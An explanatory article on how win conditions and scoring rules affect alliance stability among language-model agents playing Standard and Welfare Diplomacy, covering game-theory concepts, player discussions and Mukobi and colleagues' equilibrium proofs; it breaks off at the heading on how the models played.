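# How win conditions and scoring rules change alliance stability among language-model agents

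## The two games and the terms needed to compare them

Players in a strategy game form alliances to do well, and the scoring rule defines what doing well means. If only one player can win, a useful ally eventually becomes an obstacle. If all players can score well together, the same alliance may be worth keeping to the last turn. Researchers have studied this difference in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by having them play one another under different scoring rules and comparing how they treat their agreements. The main comparison uses two versions of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest that Allan B. Calhamer published in 1959.

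### Standard Diplomacy

Seven players each take one of the Great Powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria-Hungary (Austria for short), England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. They draw the powers at random, and nothing else in the game depends on chance. The map has 34 provinces that are supply centres, and a power may keep one military unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre it controls. Russia starts with four centres and the other six powers with three each, which leaves twelve without an owner.

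Under Renegade Game Studios' rulebook, *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), a game year consists of a Spring turn, a Fall turn and a Winter adjustment. Before each Spring and Fall turn, players negotiate openly or in private, for 30 minutes the first time and 15 minutes after that. They may say anything, and no promise is binding, even in writing. Players then secretly write orders for their units and reveal them simultaneously. A player who has agreed to a joint attack must therefore commit units to it before knowing whether the partner has done the same. Players do not negotiate in Winter. Those with more centres than units may build new units, and those with more units than centres must disband the excess.

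A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit's order. A fleet at sea can also carry an army across the water. Only one unit may occupy a province, and every unit has a strength of one, so an unsupported attack on an unsupported defender fails. Each supporting unit adds one to the strength of the unit it supports. Players can support each other's units, so allies can strengthen each other's attacks and defences.

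In Spring 1902 of the rulebook's sample game, the Turkish player orders an army in Bulgaria to attack Rumania, a supply centre occupied by a Russian fleet. A Turkish fleet in the Black Sea supports the attack, giving it a force of two. The attack fails because two Russian armies support the fleet in Rumania, giving the defence a force of three. In the Fall turn, the Turkish player attacks again with Austrian help. An Austrian army in Serbia supports the attack, raising its force to three. Attacking a supporting unit normally cancels its support, so an Austrian army in Vienna attacks the supporting Russian army in Galicia, and a Turkish unit in Armenia attacks the other. This leaves the Russian fleet with a force of one, and the Turkish army takes Rumania. Without the two Austrian orders, the forces would have been two against two and the attack would have failed.

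The sample game stops soon after, but the position leaves Austria exposed for having helped Turkey. Serbia is a supply centre too, and it borders both Bulgaria and Rumania, where Turkish armies now stand. If the Turkish player orders the army in Bulgaria into Serbia next Spring, with support from Rumania, the Austrian army there has to retreat unless a second Austrian unit has stayed behind to support it. Austria would have guarded the border against an open enemy, but it has little reason to keep a second unit there against an ally when that unit could be fighting Russia. The Turkish player may also know from the negotiations where the other Austrian armies are going.

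The win condition makes such an attack worth considering. The first player to control 18 supply centres after a Fall turn wins the game alone, which is called a solo victory. Since 18 is more than half of the 34 centres, only one player can reach it. The surviving players may instead agree to share a draw, whose value depends on the scoring system they have chosen. But as Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* for newcomers point out, no player starts with the power to eliminate another, and a player who lies all the time will run out of willing allies. Good play in the standard game depends largely on timing, because a player needs others to survive but, in the words of the full rulebook, "must eventually stand alone" to win.

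### Welfare Diplomacy

Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, kept the map, the units and the negotiations and changed three rules.

1. After each Winter, every player receives Welfare Points equal to the number of supply centres the player controls minus the number of his or her units on the board.
2. The game ends after a fixed number of years, whoever holds what.
3. There is no winner. Each player tries to collect as many Welfare Points as possible, whatever the others collect.

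Players may also disband as many units as they like in Winter, which makes the first rule usable. The standard game lets a player decline to build a unit, usually as a gesture to a neighbour, but only Welfare Diplomacy awards a point for this every year. Players keep their points even if they later lose every centre.

A position published by Mukobi and colleagues shows the choice that players face in winter. It comes from Fall 1903, in a game due to end after Winter 1910. Russia holds five centres (Moscow, St Petersburg, Warsaw, Sevastopol and Rumania) and has two units, an army in Ukraine and a fleet in Rumania. If the Fall turn changes nothing, Russia scores 5 − 2 = 3 points that winter by keeping both units, 5 − 0 = 5 by disbanding both, and none by building up to the limit of five units.

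The two extra points come with a risk, because the five centres are now empty. An empty centre stays with its owner only until another player's unit occupies it at the end of a Fall turn, and Russia cannot build again before the next Winter. Turkey has a single army, in Constantinople, which can reach Bulgaria in Spring 1904 and Rumania in the Fall without support, because no units are defending them.

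Eight winters remain, counting that of 1903. If Russia kept two units and all five centres throughout, it would collect 24 points. With no units and peaceful neighbours, it would collect 40. With no units and one Turkish army taking a centre every year, it would collect 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 and then nothing. A real Russian player would presumably rebuild, and other powers might step in, so the last figure is a worst case for an attack by a single army. Whether disarming scores better than keeping two units therefore depends on what the neighbours do.

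### Terms from game theory

In a *zero-sum game*, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, which need not be zero. Standard Diplomacy is an example. If a solo victory is worth one point and a draw divides that point among the survivors, the seven scores always add up to one. Players can still cooperate in such a game. Austria and Turkey both gained from their joint attack, but at Russia's expense, and no agreement could have left all seven players better off.

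In a *general-sum game*, the players' combined score can rise or fall. In Welfare Diplomacy, the total points awarded each winter equal the number of centres that players own minus the number of units on the board. In the Fall 1903 position, the seven powers own 28 centres and have 12 units, so they would share 16 points that winter. If they disbanded every unit, the total would be 28, or 34 if they had also occupied the six unowned centres. Each disbanded unit adds a point to the total, while capturing another player's centre only moves a point between players by itself.

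An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. Every outcome of Standard Diplomacy is Pareto-efficient, even a solo victory that leaves the other six players with nothing, because any gain for one of them must come from the winner's share. Welfare Diplomacy, however, can have inefficient outcomes. If all seven players keep as many units as the rules allow, they all score zero, but they would all score more if they disarmed together.

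A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In symbols, if *u*ᵢ is the payoff of player *i*, π the full set of strategies and π₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone except *i*, then *u*ᵢ(π) ≥ *u*ᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every player *i* and every alternative strategy π′ᵢ. A strategy is a complete plan that includes what a player will do if others break their word, so whether disarmament is an equilibrium in Welfare Diplomacy depends on how players would respond to an attack. If the plan is for everyone to disarm and stay disarmed whatever happens, it is not an equilibrium, because the Turkish player would gain by keeping one army and marching it into Rumania. Disarmament may be an equilibrium if all the other players would respond by taking back more than any attacker gains.

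Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that the concept has limits. It covers only one player deviating at a time, whereas in Diplomacy two players can easily turn on the rest together. It also assumes that players know each other's strategies, but in a real game a player can announce a plan to punish attackers and then do nothing when an attack comes.

### What a language-model agent is

A language model takes in text and produces text. To make one play a game, researchers connect it to a program that describes the game in writing and translates the model's answers into moves. Mukobi and colleagues did this with general-purpose models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, without training them further for the game. Newer models have since replaced these, but the setup does not depend on a particular model.

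Each model receives standing instructions that give its assigned power, the Welfare Diplomacy rules and the reply format. It also receives the current state of the game, which includes summaries of earlier negotiations, the current turn's messages visible to that player, everyone's orders from the last three turns, and lists of who owns each centre and where each unit can go. The model returns private reasoning, a list of orders in a short notation ("A LON H" means that the army in London holds) and messages to one or more of the other powers. In most of the games, this exchange ran for three rounds per turn and the program carried out only the orders from the last round, so a model could change its orders after reading the others' messages.

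A model learns what counts as success from its instructions. Mukobi and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points and not to worry about having more than anyone else. They also advised that a player needs some military power to enforce agreements and fend off invasion, but that one with strong peaceful alliances might benefit from disbanding units. A model that disarms under these instructions may be responding to the incentive, the advice or both.

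Other designs add more software around the model. In *Richelieu*, Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) built an agent for Standard Diplomacy. It first estimates the other powers' intentions and sets an intermediate goal, which it checks against a memory of earlier games. It then negotiates, judging whether the others are telling the truth, and finally issues orders. If such an agent keeps or breaks an alliance, the surrounding program may have influenced that decision as much as the model did.

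Both groups relied on *self-play*, in which copies of the same agent fill every seat. Guan and colleagues used it to fill their agent's memory with experience. Mukobi and colleagues used it as a test, for instance by having seven copies of GPT-4 play the seven powers of Welfare Diplomacy. Self-play requires no human players or second agent, but each copy faces only opponents that tend to play as it does.

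### Two senses of a stable alliance

People call an alliance stable when it has lasted. Anyone can check this in the game's record by looking up when the agreement began and whether a member ever attacked another. Mukobi and colleagues instead call an outcome stable when it gives the players no strong incentive to deviate. A record of past moves is not enough to establish this.

In Fall 1903, after almost three years, the seven powers were still exchanging assurances of peace, and most had announced that their units would hold. Their peace was stable in the first sense. If the Russian player had disbanded both units and the Turkish army had taken one centre a year, Turkey would have ended the game with 25 points more than if that army had stood still. The peace was also stable in the second sense if the other powers would have responded by taking enough Turkish centres to cancel that gain.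 If they would only have sent worried messages, the peace had lasted because no power had tried to take advantage of it.

An alliance can also end by accident when every member has good reason to keep it, because the standard rules require a player to carry out a legal order even if he or she wrote it by mistake.

Researchers can test whether an alliance is stable in the second sense by calculating what each player could gain by breaking the agreement, or by adding a player that will break it whenever it can gain by doing so, and counting the points it wins. Both methods aim to measure *exploitability*, the most that a player or a small group could gain by deviating while everyone else keeps to their strategies. For single players, it is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Self-play alone rarely reveals exploitability, because seven copies of an agent that never considers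 attacking will keep the peace for ten years under almost any rules, and their record will look the same as that of seven agents that considered attacking but knew the others would retaliate.

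## What different scoring rules reward: analysis and the experience of human players

### Why alliances form and do not settle

The players in a two-player zero-sum game have no reason to form an alliance. With three players, two can gain by allying against the third, as Austria and Turkey did against Russia, but the third can then try to win one of them over.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal must divide $100 by majority vote. Ann and Ben agree to take $50 each, which leaves Cal with nothing. Cal offers Ben $60 to change sides and would keep $40. Ann would now get nothing, so she offers Cal $50, and the bargaining starts again. No split can end it, because any two people who hold less than $100 between them can vote to take all of it and share the difference. To be stable, a split would have to give each of the three possible pairs $100, so the pairs' totals would add up to $300. But those totals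 always add up to $200, because each person belongs to two pairs. Even after an equal three-way split, any two people hold only $66.67 and can do better by dropping the third.

This depends on the prize being fixed. If the three could produce $150 together, while any two could still get only $100 on their own, a split of $50 each would hold, because every pair would already have that much.

Gomes (2014) traces the question of which coalition will form to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 founding work on game theory, and studies a version in which three players can write binding agreements. If Ann and Ben signed such an agreement, the bargaining would end. Standard Diplomacy has no binding agreements, so the bargaining stays open, although changing sides takes longer than in a vote because a player has to turn armies around.

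Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) define this difficulty precisely in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. They hold the strategies of all but two players fixed. Those two face an *alliance dilemma* if each does better when both cooperate than when neither does or when cooperating alone, but each also has a reason to defect. The reason may be greed, because a player does even better by cheating a cooperative partner, or fear, because being cheated is worse than if neither had cooperated. Of 1,000 symmetric three-player games they generated with random payoffs and two actions per player, 54% contained such a dilemma.

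Their game *Gifting* gives players both motives. Each of the three players starts with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins one point, and players who tie for the lead share it. If everyone throws away all their chips, they tie at zero and get a third of a point each. If two players exchange chips and the third gets none, those two get half a point each. But if one player gives a chip and the partner throws one away instead of giving one back, the partner wins the whole point and the giver gets nothing.

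Hughes and colleagues trained three small neural networks on this game by trial and error, and all three learned to throw their chips away. When the researchers replaced one network with a program that copied another's behaviour, the copied network learned to give, and the two shared the point. When two of the three networks could sign binding contracts, they consistently shut out the third. When all three could sign, they competed for partners and their rewards fluctuated during training, much as the example of Ann, Ben and Cal suggests. These networks had no language and had learned only this game, so the experiment shows how the incentives work but not what a language model would do.

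### Draw-size and sum-of-squares scoring

Games of standard Diplomacy often end in a draw, so what a player can expect from an alliance depends heavily on how the scoring system values draws. The website webDiplomacy uses two systems. In both, the players put points into a pot and a solo winner takes all of it. Under *draw-size scoring*, *k* surviving players who agree to a draw receive 1/*k* of the pot each. Under *sum-of-squares scoring*, a survivor *i* who holds *c*ᵢ supply centres receives

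*c*ᵢ² / Σⱼ *c*ⱼ²,

where the sum runs over all survivors. Players have also proposed *proportional scoring*, under which a survivor in a draw receives *c*ᵢ/34.

If France holds 15 centres, Russia 12 and England 7, the squares are 225, 144 and 49, which add up to 418. France's share under sum-of-squares scoring is therefore 225/418, or 53.8%. If France and Russia then eliminate England and agree to a draw, they must end with 17 centres each, because any other division of the 34 centres would give one of them a solo victory.

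| Scoring rule | France (15) | Russia (12) | England (7) | France and Russia at 17 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw-size | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% each |
| Sum-of-squares | 53.8% | 34.4% | 11.7% | 50% each |
| Proportional | 44.1% | 35.3% | 20.6% | 50% each |

Under draw-size scoring, France and Russia both gain almost 17 percentage points by eliminating England, so they have good reason to work together. Under sum-of-squares scoring, Russia would still gain by doing this from the same position, but France would lose almost four points, so France would do better to protect England. If one centre passed from Russia to England, France's share would rise to 54.9% without France capturing anything, and if one passed the other way, it would fall to 52.3%.

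An alliance between France and Russia would also become more dangerous as it succeeded. At 17 centres each, the next capture wins the game.

Players report that draw-size scoring does lead to such alliances. *Tournament Scoring*, a series of posts on a Diplomacy blog, describes "draw-whittling", in which players eliminate weak powers to increase their own share of the draw. It also reports that players rarely break an alliance to try for a solo victory, and that critics find the resulting games boring. Ann, Ben and Cal, who would change partners for any better offer, risked nothing by making one, whereas a Diplomacy player who attacks an ally and fails may lose everything. Under draw-size scoring, a player who almost wins alone also scores no more than one who settles for the same draw. In the three-player position, France receives 33.3% whether it stops at 15 centres or at 17.

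When a draw is split equally, attempting a solo victory may lower a player's score. In *Moderate scoring systems*, a 2022 discussion on the webDiplomacy forum, one player complained that such an attempt can keep others from eliminating a weak power. The attacker might then reach 17 centres in a four-way draw, worth 25%, when more cautious play would have led to a three-way draw worth 33.3%. Under sum-of-squares scoring, France would raise its share from 53.8% to 64.8% by taking one centre from each neighbour, even if it got no further. This fits the observation in the blog *Tournament Scoring* that players are more willing to take risks when centres count. The blog gives no figures on how often players break alliances under either rule, so the comparison rests on its author's experience.

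Sum-of-squares scoring weakens a different kind of alliance, in which weaker players unite to stop a leader. A contributor to the forum thread *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* (2019) calculated that a survivor with one centre receives between 1/546 and 1/184 of the pot, even if that player's single unit was vital to preventing a solo victory. Under draw-size scoring, the same player would receive an equal share. Another contributor worried that weak players would give up under sum-of-squares scoring and let someone win. The player captainmeme defended sum-of-squares scoring in the thread, arguing that a leader who wants a solo victory needs a divided board anyway and that the rule rewards keeping it divided.

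A scoring rule can also make an alliance too stable for the game, as a former webDiplomacy system shows. The system split the pot equally among the survivors in a draw, but after a solo victory it divided the pot among all players according to the centres they held. In the same position, Russia would get 33.3% from a three-way draw, but 35.3% (12/34) if it kept its 12 centres and helped France win with 18. The site dropped the system because players were making such deals, which they called "strong seconds".

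Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum*, an essay by a player who has judged tournaments, explains why such a deal is likely to last. The leader can promise second place to the most dangerous rival and has no reason to break the promise, since keeping it does not hurt the leader. The essay therefore rejects any reward for coming second in a finished game, as Calhamer had in 1974. With such a reward, Russia and France would have a durable alliance in a game that still has only one winner, but only because Russia would settle for second place.

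There is a little data on whether eliminating weak players also helps someone win outright. In the 2019 thread, nopunin10did (2019) analysed 179 standard games from the website PlayDip, where all rated games used draw-size scoring. The number of powers eliminated had no detectable link with solo victories, but the share the leading player would have had under sum-of-squares scoring had a strong one.

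The strong link is partly true by definition, as nopunin10did acknowledged, because a solo winner has more centres than any player in a draw can. A fairer test would check which mid-game positions later led to a solo victory. The result on eliminations, which does not have this problem, suggests that players who remove weak powers may be improving their share of a draw without getting closer to winning, though 179 games could easily be too few to detect a modest effect. Since every rated game on the site used the same scoring rule, the analysis cannot show whether the same people would have treated their allies differently under another rule.

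### Letting the total vary

All of these systems divide a fixed pot, so they keep the game zero-sum. The rulebook does not require this. It says that survivors share equally in a draw, and captainmeme argued that this probably means every survivor gets the same result, however many there are. For instance, a solo victory might be worth 100 points and a draw 10 points to each survivor. France and Russia would then get 10 points each with or without England, so they would gain nothing by eliminating it. The total would also vary, from 20 points for a two-way draw to 70 for a draw among all seven. In captainmeme's view, online sites use a fixed pot because they keep long-term rankings, and adding new points in every game would favour those who play most often.

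Before settling on Welfare Points, Mukobi and colleagues considered another way to let the total vary. The game would end after a fixed number of years, and each player would score in proportion to the square root of the centres held. Because the square root is concave, each further centre would add less than the one before. A player with five centres would gain 0.21 points by taking a sixth but lose 0.24 by dropping to four, so a gamble with an even chance of either would lower the player's expected score.

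In the three-player position, France would score √15 = 3.87, Russia √12 = 3.46 and England √7 = 2.65, a total of 9.98. If France and Russia eliminated England and finished with 17 centres each, each would score 4.12 and the total would fall to 8.25. France would gain only 0.25 points, so even a small risk of failure could deter it. Russia would gain 0.66 but would need France's help.

Mukobi and colleagues expected players under square-root scoring to occupy the unowned centres and then leave their units in place, at least until near the end of the game. They thought this would keep the peace but require too little skill for their purposes. Players lose no points for keeping units under this rule, so they can stay at peace behind full defences without having to trust anyone. In Welfare Diplomacy, keeping units lowers a player's score, so players have to agree on when to disarm and make sure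 that nobody can gain by attacking those who have disarmed.

They did not test the square-root rule, so their preference rests on this argument. The argument is about which game would better test cooperative capability, meaning skill at reaching shared goals. Someone who only wanted alliances to last might well choose the square root because it is less demanding for the players.

### What happens when players compare scores

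A game's total can vary and its players may still care only about doing better than the others. Let *u*ᵢ be the Welfare Points of player *i*, and suppose that each of *n* players tries to maximise the gap between that score and the average of everyone else's:

*r*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ − (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ *u*ⱼ, summed over every *j* other than *i*.

The players' gaps always add up to zero, so the game is again zero-sum, whatever the original payoffs were. Each player's points are added once in that player's own gap and subtracted in the gaps of the *n* − 1 other players, with a weight of 1/(*n* − 1) each time, which also totals one. For symmetric two-player games, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) state the stronger result that every such zero-sum game is the relative-payoff version of some other symmetric game.

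Scoring players relative to the average of the others would remove the reward for disarming together in Welfare Diplomacy. If seven players each scored three points a year and then agreed to disband two units each, they would all score five points, but their relative scores would stay at zero. If only one player disbanded a unit, that player's relative score would rise by one. Capturing a centre would raise it by 7/6, because the captor gains a point and the average of the other six falls by a sixth of a point. Under the actual rules, capturing a centre and disbanding a unit are worth the same. A player could also gain by frightening a neighbour into keeping an extra unit, because the neighbour would lose a point and everyone else's relative score would rise by a sixth of a point.

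A prize for the highest total would have a similar effect, because only one player could win it or several would have to share it. Researchers can still compare agents by their Welfare Points after the game, as long as the agents are not playing for rank.

Instructions may not stop a model from comparing its total with other players' totals. Mukobi and colleagues discouraged such comparisons in their instructions, yet in one published game GPT-4, playing Austria, wrote in its private reasoning that it had the second-highest total, that France was leading and that it needed to remain competitive with France. It then disbanded its only unit, so the comparison did not make it more aggressive on that occasion.

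### What players expected of Welfare Diplomacy

While developing Welfare Diplomacy, Mukobi and colleagues posted the rules on Reddit, two Diplomacy websites and several Discord servers, and offered small prizes for the most insightful answers to twelve questions. The questions included how skilled players would approach the game and whether all seven players were likely to make an early agreement and keep it. Nobody who replied had played the variant, so the answers are predictions from people who knew the standard game.

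The respondents expected alliances to be more stable and defence to have a slight advantage over attack. One wrote that the rules gave "more incentive to cooperate with other players". They also pointed out that players would have no draws to negotiate. But they still expected players to build up forces and expand at first, much as in the standard game, then agree to disarm in the middle years and do most of the disbanding near the end. They thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would reach an early agreement and keep to it, and they doubted that disbanding every unit would work.

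Some worried about *stalemate lines*, which are positions that a defender can hold indefinitely against any attack. A player behind such a line would have no need for allies, because they could disband their spare units and collect points every year whatever the others did.

They also thought that "stabbing", the players' word for a surprise attack on an ally, remained likely late in the game. Experience with other games that end on a fixed date supports this. Arkenstone Publishing describes a "mad centre grab" in the last year of tournament games that stop after a set number of turns and count centres. In Welfare Diplomacy, however, a player gives up points to keep the unit that makes the attack. Keeping one extra unit through the second-to-last Winter gives up one point, and taking an empty centre with it in the final year earns that point back, so the player only breaks even. Keeping it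 for the last two years gives up two points. If it takes an empty centre in each of those years, the first earns two points and the second earns one, for a net gain of one. A player who already keeps a unit for defence can take a centre in the last year without giving up any more points, and the victim has no turn left to respond.

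## When mutual disarmament is stable: the equilibrium proofs

Mukobi and colleagues proved that an early agreement to disarm can be rational in Welfare Diplomacy, though only on a board much simpler than the real one. Players who commented on the game's rules doubted that all seven powers would keep such an agreement, and they may still be right.

### Three requirements for a test of cooperation

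The proofs support a claim about what makes a game a good test of cooperative capability. Mukobi and colleagues set three requirements.

1. All players must be able to do better by working together, and doing so must be rational for each of them. In terms of game theory, the game should have one Nash equilibrium that is better than another for at least one player and worse for none. Reaching the better one should take skill.
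2. Skilled play should rely on cooperation among all the players more than on betrayal, or on deals that some players make at the expense of the rest.
3. Players should have to bargain. Several efficient and stable outcomes should exist, different players should prefer different ones, and if they fail to agree they should risk ending up with something worse.

In their view, Standard Diplomacy fails all three. Every outcome is Pareto-efficient, so no equilibrium can improve on another without hurting someone. Players cannot cooperate indefinitely because only one can win, and even a temporary alliance works against somebody. A skilled player therefore probably spends much of the game deceiving and obstructing others. There is also no outcome that all seven players would want to avoid, so a breakdown in talks cannot leave them all worse off.

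Mukobi and colleagues accept that smaller groups of players can have their own bargaining problems, and they make an exception for a coalition that plays for a draw, whose members can cooperate to the end. This exception covers a lot of actual play. Under draw-size scoring, France and Russia had good reason to stay allied until they eliminated England, and keeping such an alliance together takes skill. Standard Diplomacy fails the requirements because they concern cooperation among all the players, and an alliance can last for years without including everyone.

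The argument also assumes that players divide a fixed pot. If every survivor of a draw received 10 points, as in one reading of the rulebook, five players would do better in a seven-way draw than in a two-way draw, and none would do worse.

### The toy board

The full map of Welfare Diplomacy is too complicated to work out the game's equilibria by hand, so Mukobi and colleagues designed a smaller board. Each player starts with one home centre and one unit in it. The home province can be reached only through one neighbouring province, which contains a neutral centre that nobody owns yet. All the neutral provinces border one another. With six players, the board has twelve centres.

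The players follow a common plan in a game of *T* years. On the first turn, each moves into the neutral province next to home. The units stay there until the Winter of year *k*, when everyone disbands and gives no further orders. If one player departs from the plan, the others take enough of that player's centres to cancel any gain.

A player who owns two centres and keeps one unit scores one point a year. From year *k* onwards, the player has no unit and scores two. The total for each player is therefore

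*T* + (*T* − *k* + 1),

or one point for every year of the game and a second point for every year from *k* to the end. In a ten-year game, disarming in year 1 gives each player 20 points and disarming in year 10 gives 11. (In their main text, Mukobi and colleagues write that players who wait until the last Winter score only then, but the formula in their proof gives them a point in each earlier year too.)

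With six or more players, this plan is a Nash equilibrium for every disarmament year *k* except *T* − 2 (Theorem 1). Every player loses a point for each year of delay, so they all do better by disarming earlier. Disarming in year 1 is Pareto-efficient, because every centre then earns a point every year and players lose no points for units. It is also an equilibrium except in a three-year game, where year 1 is year *T* − 2.

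| Winter in which all disarm, ten-year game | Points per player | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | Yes |
| Year 7 | 14 | Yes |
| Year 8 | 13 | No |
| Year 9 | 12 | Yes |
| Year 10 | 11 | Yes |

### Why early disarmament is harder to protect

Players can enforce the plan most easily if they wait until the last Winter to disarm. Until then, every neutral province has a unit in it, and no unit can enter an occupied province without support. A player could build a second unit at home, but it would border only that player's own neutral province, so it could not support an attack on anyone else's.

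The only tempting way to cheat is to disarm early. If a player called Dan disbands his unit in year 5, he scores two points that year instead of one. In year 6, one opponent moves through Dan's neutral province into his home, a second follows and occupies the neutral province, and Dan scores nothing. This cancels the point he gained, and he falls another point behind every year after that. Two opponents are enough to do this, so the late plan works with as few as three players.

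If everyone is due to disarm before the last year, the threat comes from a player who stays armed or rearms. Suppose the disarmament date is year 1, but Dan keeps the unit in his neutral province and builds another at home. During year 2 he can take two undefended centres from other players. His opponents cannot respond until Winter, when each can build one unit if Dan has not taken their home centre. He can reach only one home centre in year 2, so at least four of his five opponents can rebuild.

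Those four then have to coordinate. In the proof, they attack Dan's units to stop them from supporting each other, and they block his home province so that a new unit cannot get out. They also use the rule that if two of them order units into the same empty province with equal strength, neither gets in, but a unit they have just driven out of a neighbouring province may not retreat there either. For each combination of centres and units that Dan could have after his first year of attacks, Mukobi and colleagues find a response that leaves him no better off by the end of the game than if he had disarmed, unless the game ends too soon.

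The paper concludes that the better equilibria demand more cooperative capability, because players who disarm early must be able to organise a joint response from nothing. That response can be more or less forgiving. The others could strip Dan of his centres for good, or give him another chance and return to the earlier peace. Forgiveness leads to higher *Nash welfare*, the product of all the players' payoffs, but it requires the players to rebuild trust.

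Mukobi and colleagues suggest using this ranking of equilibria to compare groups of agents. Early disarmament is good evidence of skill only if the players would retaliate against an attack. Six players who disarm in year 1 and would never rearm also score 20 points each, as long as none attacks.

### The final years

In a ten-year game, the plan fails if the disarmament date is year 8. A player who follows it scores two points in each of the last three years, or six in total. Dan can do better by building a second unit in year 8 instead of disbanding. He then has two centres and two units, so he scores nothing that year. In year 9 he takes two more centres and keeps both units, which gives him 4 − 2 = 2 points. In one of the positions that can follow, his opponents cannot stop him from taking a fifth centre in year 10. He then disbands both units and scores five, for a three-year total of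 seven.

If the game lasted one more year, this would be a mistake, because his opponents could take all five undefended centres in year 11. He would then have seven points from four years instead of the eight he could have had.

If the date is year 9, Dan only has time to break even, because he scores nothing in year 9 and four points in year 10, instead of the two he would score each year under the plan. If the date is year 10, he has no turns left to attack. The arithmetic is similar for a late surprise attack on the full board.

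A player who disarms on time in year 1 and rearms in year 8 cannot gain in the same way. The new unit starts at home and gets no further than another player's neutral province in its first year, so it cannot occupy an opponent's home and prevent that opponent from building. Dan's unit was already in his neutral province when the others disbanded, so he was one move ahead. On this board, a player gains most by cheating in the Winter when everyone is supposed to disarm, and players who get through that Winter safely face less risk afterwards.

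### Two players who want the same centre

On the first toy board, everyone gets an equal share, so the players can bargain only over the date. For Theorem 2, Mukobi and colleagues added a seventh player, whose home borders one of the six existing neutral provinces. Two players, say Eve and Finn, now border the same neutral centre, and only one can own it.

In one plan, Eve lets Finn have it and everyone disarms in the first Winter. Over ten years, Eve scores 10 points and each of the others scores 20. In the opposite plan, Finn gives way, and Eve and Finn swap scores. Both plans are Pareto-efficient Nash equilibria by Theorem 2, again with an exception for three-year games. Eve and Finn each prefer the plan in which the other gives way.

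If neither gives way, both may keep ordering their units into the province and blocking each other every turn. Each then has one centre and one unit, and scores nothing while this continues. Eve would do better to accept even the plan that is worse for her, but the same is true for Finn, so each has a reason to hold out in the hope that the other will give in, and the theorem does not determine which of them should.

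Mukobi and colleagues expect similar disputes on the real board in the Balkans, where Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy can compete for Serbia, Rumania, Bulgaria and Greece. Even if everyone wants to be fair, seven players cannot divide 34 centres equally. The closest they can get is five centres each for six players and four for the seventh.

### From the toy board to the real one

Mukobi and colleagues expect some version of Theorem 1 to hold on the full map, but they have not proved it. Distance is one reason for doubt. On the toy board, a newly built unit can reach any opponent's neutral centre in two moves, or one year. On the real board, a fleet built in London needs seven moves to reach the Turkish port of Smyrna, so it would arrive in the fourth year after England built it. If Turkey broke an agreement to disarm, Russia, Austria and Italy would have to provide most of the response.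 Most powers also have three home centres and can build up to three units in one Winter, which helps the attacker as well as the defenders. If retaliation takes longer to arrive, the unsafe period before the end of the game is probably longer than on the toy board.

The proof also requires every player to know the plan. Suppose five players intend to disarm in year 4, but the sixth thinks the date is year 1. The sixth player disarms early, which violates the others' plan, so they take its centres, even though all six wanted peace and would have kept to either date. Negotiation can prevent this misunderstanding, but players must still judge whether the others intend to keep the agreement.

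The threat of punishment may also not be credible. When Dan attacks, the plan requires Eve to build a unit even if he has taken nothing from her, and she loses a point every year she keeps it. She may prefer to stay disarmed and leave the fighting to the others. The plan can still be a Nash equilibrium in that case, because nobody has to carry out the threat if everyone follows the plan. A *subgame-perfect* equilibrium is stricter, since it requires the players' strategies to remain in their interest after any sequence of moves, including an attack. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that their plans may not meet this standard.

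A fixed final year can make credible threats impossible, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. If they play it a known number of times, both will defect in the last round. Neither then gains anything by cooperating in the second-to-last round, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

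This does not happen in every game with a known end. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions, if the game is long enough, subgame-perfect equilibria can support almost any average payoff that is possible in the game and gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet these conditions because its last round has only one equilibrium, so players cannot use that round to reward or punish earlier behaviour. The theorem also assumes that players repeat the same game each round, whereas in Welfare Diplomacy a player who loses a centre starts the next year in a weaker position. It therefore answers the general objection to fixed endings, but it does not show that Eve would fight.

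Theorem 1 also covers only a single player breaking the agreement. In *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) studied games where, as in Diplomacy, players can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. They argued that an agreement must then be self-enforcing, and that to be so it must be a Nash equilibrium, but that this is not sufficient because a group of players may all gain by deviating together.

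On the six-player board, a second attacker can leave the defenders outnumbered. Suppose Dan and Eve both stay armed and each builds a second unit while the other four disarm. In the first year, each can take one opponent's home centre and another opponent's neutral centre. The two opponents who lose their home centres cannot build. The other two can build one unit each, so the attackers have four units against two. Dan attacking alone would have had two units against at least four. If Dan and Eve went on to take all twelve centres and then disarmed, each would score six points a year instead of two.

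But they would first have to trust each other, because whichever of them disarmed first would be exposed to the other, just as their victims had been. Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain why this matters for defining a stable agreement. In a *strong Nash equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, no group of any size can gain by deviating together. Moreno and Wooders consider this too strict, because members of the group might go on to betray one another. A *coalition-proof* equilibrium has to withstand only joint deviations that would themselves hold together. Mutual disarmament might meet this weaker standard if Dan and Eve could not rely on each other, but Theorem 1 does not establish whether they could.

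## The same models under solo-victory and welfare rules

The players in the proofs can disarm safely because they have a plan for punishing anyone who attacks. To see what language models would do, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of each model play full games of Welfare Diplomacy against one another. They also had copies of GPT-4 play the standard game, to compare how often players took centres from each other under the two sets of rules. They presented the study at a 2023 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and its results describe the models of that year.

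### How the models played

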